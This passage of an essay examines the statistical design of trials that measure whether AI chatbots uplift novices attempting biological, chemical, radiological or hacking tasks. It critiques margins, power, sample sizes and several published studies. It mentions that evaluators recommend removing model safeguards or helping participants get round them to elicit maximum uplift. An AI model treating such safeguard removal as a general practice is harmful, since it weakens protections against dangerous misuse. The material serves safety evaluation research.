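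Showing full equivalence requires two one-sided tests, one to show that the effect is below the upper margin and one to show that it is above the lower margin. A non-inferiority trial uses only one, to show that a new drug is not worse than an old one by more than the margin. According to the US FDA guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016), companies use this design to provide evidence that a drug works, usually when a superiority trial is not an option.

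Uplift trials also need only one test, which checks whether the uplift could be above the upper margin. A chatbot that makes people worse at a dangerous task is no threat in that respect. The arithmetic is the same as for non-inferiority, but the name fits badly because the concern here is that the AI arm does better.

Researchers fix the margin, run the trial and calculate an upper confidence bound, which at the one-sided 5% level is the estimated uplift plus 1.645 standard errors. This is also the upper end of a two-sided 90% interval. If the bound is below the margin, they can claim no meaningful uplift. When the true uplift equals the margin, about 5% of trials would produce a bound below it.

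With a margin of 5 percentage points, the possible results look like this:

| 90% interval for uplift, in points | What it supports |
|---|---|
| −3 to +3 | No meaningful uplift |
| +1 to +4 | A real uplift, too small to matter |
| −2 to +9 | Nothing definite |
| +2 to +9 | A real uplift that may or may not matter |
| +6 to +14 | A meaningful uplift |

Active Site's laboratory trial shows why the margin has to be set before the results are known. The one-sided upper bound on uplift in completing the core tasks is about 5.4 percentage points, calculated with the method that reproduces the interval in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial would have narrowly failed to rule out meaningful uplift with a margin of 5 points but would have ruled it out with a margin of 6, so someone who chose the margin after seeing the results could have reached either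 conclusion.

### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian analysis calculates the probability that the uplift is below the margin, given the data and starting assumptions (the prior). Researchers might decide in advance to claim no meaningful uplift if that probability is at least 95%.

If every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible before the trial, Active Site's counts of 4 in 77 and 5 in 76 give about a 94% probability that the uplift is below 5 percentage points, and about a 7% probability that AI more than doubles the success rate. The published interval from Active Site's own model, which pooled all five tasks, implies a higher probability, roughly 13%, that AI at least doubles success on a typical task.

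Posterior probabilities are easier to understand than confidence bounds and closer to what a decision-maker wants to know. But the prior can determine the conclusion. Someone who starts out 96% sure that a model is harmless could pass a 95% test before collecting any data. Researchers should therefore report the result under several priors, including one that gives a large uplift substantial probability.

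### Who should choose the margin

In a drug trial, past evidence limits the choice of margin. If an old drug saves 10 more patients in every 100 than a placebo, a new drug that saves at most 5 fewer than the old one keeps at least half the benefit. The international guideline ICH E10, as quoted in stat-wiki's *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Trial Design*, says the margin rests on statistical reasoning and clinical judgement and should usually be "suitably conservative".

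The margin in an uplift trial, meaning the largest uplift that would still count as not meaningful, has to come from an estimate of harm. Drug trials can base their margin on the known effect of an older drug, but uplift trials have no equivalent. Suppose that 20 people a year attempt some kind of attack, that a laboratory trial covers one stage of it, and that the other stages together succeed 5% of the time. If the success rate at the laboratory stage rises by 5 percentage points, the chance that an attempted attack succeeds rises by 0.25 percentage points, which means one extra successful attack every 20 years on average. Whether that is tolerable is not a statistical question, and depends on how many people an attack would kill.

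The developer also shouldn't choose the margin alone, since a wide margin makes it easier to release a model. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want regulators to set thresholds that trigger closer oversight. That seems right, with specialists supplying the estimates of attempts and harm. These estimates will be rough, but any margin depends on such guesses, and others can check them only if they are stated.

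Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to express uplift as a ratio, and give fivefold as an example of a worrying level. When success is rare, a ratio can be a poor guide to harm. A rise from 0.001% to 0.005% is fivefold but adds 0.04 successes per thousand attempts. A rise from 10% to 15% is only 1.5-fold but adds 50 per thousand.

If someone in the treatment arm succeeds and nobody in the control arm does, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag" that requires the highest level of scrutiny. In a small trial, it can easily be a false alarm. With 77 people per arm and a true success rate of 1% in both, a useless model would raise the flag about a quarter of the time.

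### How many people it takes

For a pass-or-fail outcome with the same true success rate *p* in both arms, the number of people needed in each arm is approximately:

people per arm = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / margin²

Here *z*₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% significance level and *z*₂ is 1.282 for 90% power. In this setting, power is the chance of passing the test when the model really makes no difference.

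Active Site's controls succeeded 6.6% of the time. Ruling out a rise of 5 points therefore takes:

(1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.066 × 0.934 / 0.05² ≈ 420 people per arm

Active Site's trial had 77 participants in one group and 76 in the other. If the model made no difference, a trial of that size would have roughly a one in three chance of ruling out a rise of 5 percentage points in the success rate. It could reliably rule out only a rise of about 12 points or more, and a 12-point rise would nearly triple the success rate.

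That formula assumes the true uplift is exactly zero, which is optimistic because most models probably help a little. The last column below shows the required sample size if the true uplift is 2 points.

| Margin | AI success rate at the margin | People per arm if true uplift is 0 | People per arm if true uplift is 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 9.6% | 1,170 | 12,000 |
| 5 points | 11.6% | 420 | 1,330 |
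| 10 points | 16.6% | 110 | 190 |
| 12 points | 18.6% | 75 | 120 |

The required size of the trial also depends on whether the margin is absolute or a ratio. As the task gets easier, one type of margin requires a larger trial and the other a smaller one.

| Success without AI | People per arm to rule out +5 points | Ratio that +5 points allows | People per arm to rule out a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
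| 2% | 130 | 3.5 | 1,750 |
| 6.6% | 420 | 1.8 | 500 |
| 20% | 1,100 | 1.25 | 140 |

The figures in the first row are rough because the formula is less accurate when there are very few successes. When a task is hard, a small trial can rule out a large absolute rise in the success rate, but it may not rule out that the model triples people's chances of success.

Recruiting 840 novices for eight weeks of laboratory work would be very hard, but a trial can need fewer people if it scores their performance instead of counting successes. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, ruling out a 5-point gain takes about 275 people per arm, or about 140 after adjusting for a baseline test that correlates at 0.7 with the final score. However, a 5-point gain on a rubric may mean something very different from 5 more successes per hundred people.

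### Showing that the trial could have found something

A narrow interval around zero supports a claim of no meaningful uplift only if the trial has assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a real effect. A US government notice on GovInfo about drug-trial guidance calls this particularly important in non-inferiority and equivalence trials. In some diseases, even effective drugs sometimes fail to beat a placebo, so when two drugs perform equally well in a trial, both may have worked, or the trial may have been unable to detect the effect of either. One remedy is to add a third arm that gets a placebo.

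An uplift trial needs an extra arm that gets something known to help. Expert coaching is the obvious choice. If coached novices do clearly better than the internet-only controls, then the task is learnable, the scale can detect improvement and the participants are trying. If coaching makes no difference either, a null result for the chatbot is very weak evidence of no uplift.

The coached arm can be small. If coaching raised success from 6.6% to 40%, about 25 people in that arm would be enough to show it. But that would only prove the trial can detect a very large effect. The main arms still need enough people to detect an effect as small as the margin.

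A coach standing at the bench also helps in ways a chatbot can't, such as by taking over a pipette. A closer comparison would have experts type their answers into the same chat window the AI arm uses. That would test whether written advice can help with this task at all, and participants would not have to know whether a person or a model was answering.

Finding a clear uplift shows that a trial can detect one, so Zhang and colleagues' biology questions needed no coached arm. The trials with null results did need a coached arm, but none of them had one.

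### Getting the most from the model, the people and the task

A trial can support a claim about the most a model could add only if participants use the model well. The reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues includes advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. Most interviewees thought participants in a test of maximum uplift should be trained in using AI or already know the tools. Several said people use the models less than researchers expect, while others had seen people rely on the chatbot so much that they forgot they could also search the web. The interviewees also recommended removing the safeguards or helping participants get round them, and testing any custom chat interface beforehand, because an awkward one discourages people from using it.

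Participants also need to be motivated, since real attackers may be very persistent. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a fair hourly rate plus bonuses for reaching milestones. But bonuses also give the control arm a reason to cheat, so a trial that offers them needs closer monitoring.

The participants have to match the people the claim is about, and a claim that covers both novices and experts needs enough people in each group. McCaslin and colleagues warn that practical limits can lead organisations to recruit their own employees or people with security clearances, who may be more skilled than the attackers of concern.

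The task should leave participants room to improve, and their results should be independent of one another. In a laboratory, one participant can contaminate equipment that others then use. If that ruins ten people's samples on the same day, those ten failures provide less information than ten independent failures would.

Finally, the claim can cover only the models that people used.

### Why carelessness favours the reassuring answer

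Sloppy work usually hides any real effect, which hurts researchers who hope to find uplift in a superiority trial but helps those trying to show that there is no meaningful uplift.

Suppose the margin is 5 points and the model, used well, raises success from 6.6% to 14.6%, a true uplift of 8 points. But suppose participants get only half that benefit because nobody showed them how to use the model, and 30% of the controls secretly use it and also get half the benefit. The AI arm then succeeds 10.6% of the time and the controls 7.8%, a difference of 2.8 points. With 2,000 people per arm, the researchers would wrongly declare "no meaningful uplift" nearly four times out of five. They would almost never make that mistake in a trial of the same size without these two problems.

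Grading errors have a similar effect on pass-or-fail outcomes. If graders wrongly pass 5% of failed attempts and wrongly fail 10% of successful ones, the measured difference shrinks by 15%. Random errors in scores increase the standard deviation, so a margin set in standard deviations is easier to meet with a noisy test. If half the variance in scores is noise, a true effect of 0.30 standard deviations looks like 0.21. Researchers can avoid this by setting the margin in points or success rates.

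Intention-to-treat analysis, the usual safeguard, is not the cautious choice when the claim is no uplift, because people who were assigned the chatbot but never opened it pull the estimated effect towards zero. Medical researchers often analyse a non-inferiority trial twice, once with everyone as assigned and once with only those who followed the instructions, and check that the results agree. The second analysis has its own selection bias, but a claim of no uplift should hold in both.

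### Is 0.005 the right threshold?

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI in the first of its 33 guidelines. It accepts a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. The stricter threshold is meant to keep early false positives from setting bad precedents in a young field.

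A stricter significance threshold is sensible for claims that AI makes programmers or students more productive, but in a safety test the loss of power matters more. With 77 people per arm, a trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 20% at Active Site's one-sided 5% level. At a two-sided 0.005 level, the chance drops below 40%. If a developer treats a non-significant result as showing that the model is safe, the stricter threshold makes the developer more likely to miss a real increase in risk.

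The same threshold would work well in an equivalence trial because it limits how often researchers wrongly declare a model harmless. A one-sided 0.005 level raises the sample needed to rule out a 5-point rise from about 420 people per arm to about 735. A strict threshold is therefore useful in a safety trial if it applies to the claim of no meaningful uplift, while a looser one can apply to the claim of uplift.

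The 33 guidelines cover most of what a trial needs to support a claim of no meaningful uplift. They recommend that researchers set a threshold for practical importance before the trial and state in the abstract whether it tests superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence. But they only suggest that researchers "consider equivalence testing" when they expect little or no effect, and such testing should be compulsory for a safety claim.

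Vaccaro and colleagues start from the harm that missing a danger could cause. They want 95% power at the 0.05 significance level, lenient corrections for multiple tests, and equivalence tests for any result that is not significant. This fits the problem better, but their example threshold undoes much of the benefit. If the smallest uplift of concern is fivefold and 6.6% of controls succeed, a trial with a little over 50 people per arm has 95% power, but it could easily miss a model that doubled the success rate.

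### Amazon's rule for material uplift

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) describes a study by Amazon in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. In each field, one group used a pre-release model from the start, another had only internet access, and a third wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model.

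Amazon set its criteria in advance, which is a strength. An uplift counted as material only if it was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and amounted to at least 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans on the same measure. Only the radiological plans met these criteria.

This rule puts the burden on proving uplift. Suppose there are 25 measures, each with a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale. In biology, where 49 people used the model from the start and 90 wrote their first plans without it, an observed gain would have to be about 11 points to be significant. A true gain of 10 points, which Amazon considers material, would reach that threshold about 39% of the time. It would then have to pass again among the revised plans. The overall chance of a warning is higher because any one measure can trigger it, but the absence of a warning is weak evidence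 of safety.

Requiring uplift in both comparisons is hard to justify, because an attacker would use the model in whichever way worked. Gupta and colleagues found that in at least one field, the two effects were significant and in opposite directions. The comparison for revised plans also has the same weakness as Meta's hacking trial. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so the gain on the second day includes any improvement people would have made anyway.

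Amazon could probably get a better answer from the same data. Under the assumptions above, the upper bound for a biology measure is about 6 points above the estimate, so any estimate below 4 points would rule out a 10-point gain. To claim that no measure reaches that margin, Amazon would have to rule out a 10-point gain on every measure. Because every test would have to pass, no correction for multiple tests would be needed.

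After adding safeguards for radiological weapons, Amazon tested again and found that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The safeguards may well have worked, but Amazon chose this field because its first results were high, so a somewhat lower second result would be expected from regression to the mean even without new safeguards. A retest is more convincing if the upper bound of the new estimate is below the threshold.

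Amazon's separate test of whether plans would succeed is closer to a risk-based margin, because Gupta and colleagues took its thresholds from how often known past attempts had led to real attacks.

### Reporting what would count as safe

McCaslin and colleagues' main standard, STREAM, covers benchmarks for chemical and biological risk, but several of its 28 criteria apply equally well to trials. Under these criteria, developers should say which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, why they chose those thresholds and whether they chose them before seeing the data. They should also describe disagreements among their staff and say how long they had to consider the results before release.

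Each criterion earns a full point, half a point or nothing. The score measures how openly a developer reports a test, not how good the test is, so a trial that is far too small could still get full marks. But a developer who has to publish a rule-out threshold and its date would find it much harder to change that threshold later.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend that reports of human trials state what the sample had enough power to show. They also want developers to report the participants' experience with AI, any training they received, the models and safeguards, and what researchers did to prevent contamination. Those details are enough to judge whether a trial meets most of the conditions for a credible null result.

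### The case for describing instead of testing

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, doubt that uplift studies should test hypotheses at all. In their study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees with no laboratory experience spent three days trying to get harmless bacteria to make a protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet.

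On the first attempt, three people with the model and one without it completed all three days. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four with the model and three without it. A final test confirmed the protein for three people with the model and two without it. Both the second-attempt and final-test differences are 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −30 to +60. Experts helped anyone who got stuck in either arm, which probably made the arms more alike.

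Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal statistical tests don't make sense in these trials because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They prefer to record in detail where people go wrong and how they use the AI. In an early version of their study, a model with visual and audio input repeatedly gave people instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. This observation, which a significance test would not have provided, led them to suggest that refusing to give instructions for specific laboratory equipment might be one way to limit misuse.

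Description was also useful in Active Site's study, where notebooks and chat transcripts later showed that many participants had followed plans that could not work. This changed how people understood the null result. But differences between people are a reason to randomise and to recruit more participants. Romero-Severson and colleagues also say that regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer from these studies. But developers make yes-or-no decisions about releases, and Amazon's study informed one such decision. Developers cannot determine from notes on ten people whether an uplift is below 5 points or above 50.

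A commentary from the University of Virginia, *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), takes a middle position. It agrees that researchers should study how uplift happens, and calls for larger trials that keep the laboratory work.

Romero-Severson and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for sample size. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the AI arm should have about 100 people, so that researchers can see successes that occur about 1% of the time. With 100 people, the chance of seeing at least one such success is 63%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 people.

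They recommend tasks that very few people can complete without AI, but such tasks produce a floor effect, as in Active Site's trial, unless the model helps a great deal. They also suggest dividing the task into independent segments that everyone attempts regardless of earlier failures, which reduces that problem.

### Regular trials, with benchmarks in between

No developer can run a trial with 840 people before every release. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and AI companies launched four leading models while participants were in the laboratory. In the essay published by METR, Luca Righetti proposes running large trials on a schedule separate from model releases, perhaps twice a year, and using benchmarks to test each new model in between. The trials would show how far the benchmarks can be trusted.

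Righetti considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is between the estimated costs of two leading biology benchmarks ($0.4 million and $2.9 million), and AI companies could share the cost of such trials. Testing several models together would also reduce the number of participants needed. At 420 participants per arm, three AI arms that share one control arm need about 1,680 participants, compared with 2,520 for three separate trials.

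The proposal depends on being able to reverse a release. If a trial finds a problem, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded. Righetti acknowledges this, and adds that the plan also fails if a few months of extra risk would be intolerable or if the gap between trials is too long. For hacking, six months may be too long. At the UK AI Security Institute's estimated rate of progress, the length of the tasks that models can complete would grow about 2.4-fold in that time.

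Others have suggested ways to make the benchmarks more informative. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose finding the exact points in a large trial where AI helped and turning those into test questions for later models. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fitting a statistical model that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, and running a new trial when the prediction crosses a threshold. There is very little data to fit the model to so far, because their review of published studies contains nine uplift ratios, from five evaluations with different tasks, participants and scales. Regular trials that kept the same task and control condition would gradually supply better data.

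### How the published trials compare

None of the trials below set an upper margin for uplift and then showed that the upper confidence bound was under it, and none tested the strongest models available in December 2026. The persuasion experiments come closest to meeting the other conditions, but they found a substantial effect rather than a null result.

In the table, "sensitivity" means that the trial detected a clear benefit from AI or some other form of help. "Partly" means that the trial met a condition for only some tasks or participants, and a dash means that the published results do not show whether it met the condition.

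| Trial | Margin set first | Narrow interval | Sensitivity | Strong elicitation | Skill groups | Room on the scale | Little contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology planning | No | No | No | Partly | Students and experts | Partly | Mostly |
| RAND, biology planning | No | No | No | No | Mixed teams | Yes | – |
| Meta, hacking | No | No | No | Partly | Novices and experts | Partly | – |
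| Anthropic, virus protocols | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Experts | Partly | – |
| Los Alamos, laboratory | No | No | No | Partly | Novices | Little | Yes |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, biology questions | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Novices | Yes | Partly |
| Active Site, laboratory | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Novices | Partly | Yes |
| RAND and UK AI Security Institute, hacking | No | No | No | Partly | Novices and technical people | Partly | – |
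| Amazon, attack planning | Partly | Partly | Partly | – | Novices | Yes | – |
| UK political persuasion | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | General public | Yes | Yes |
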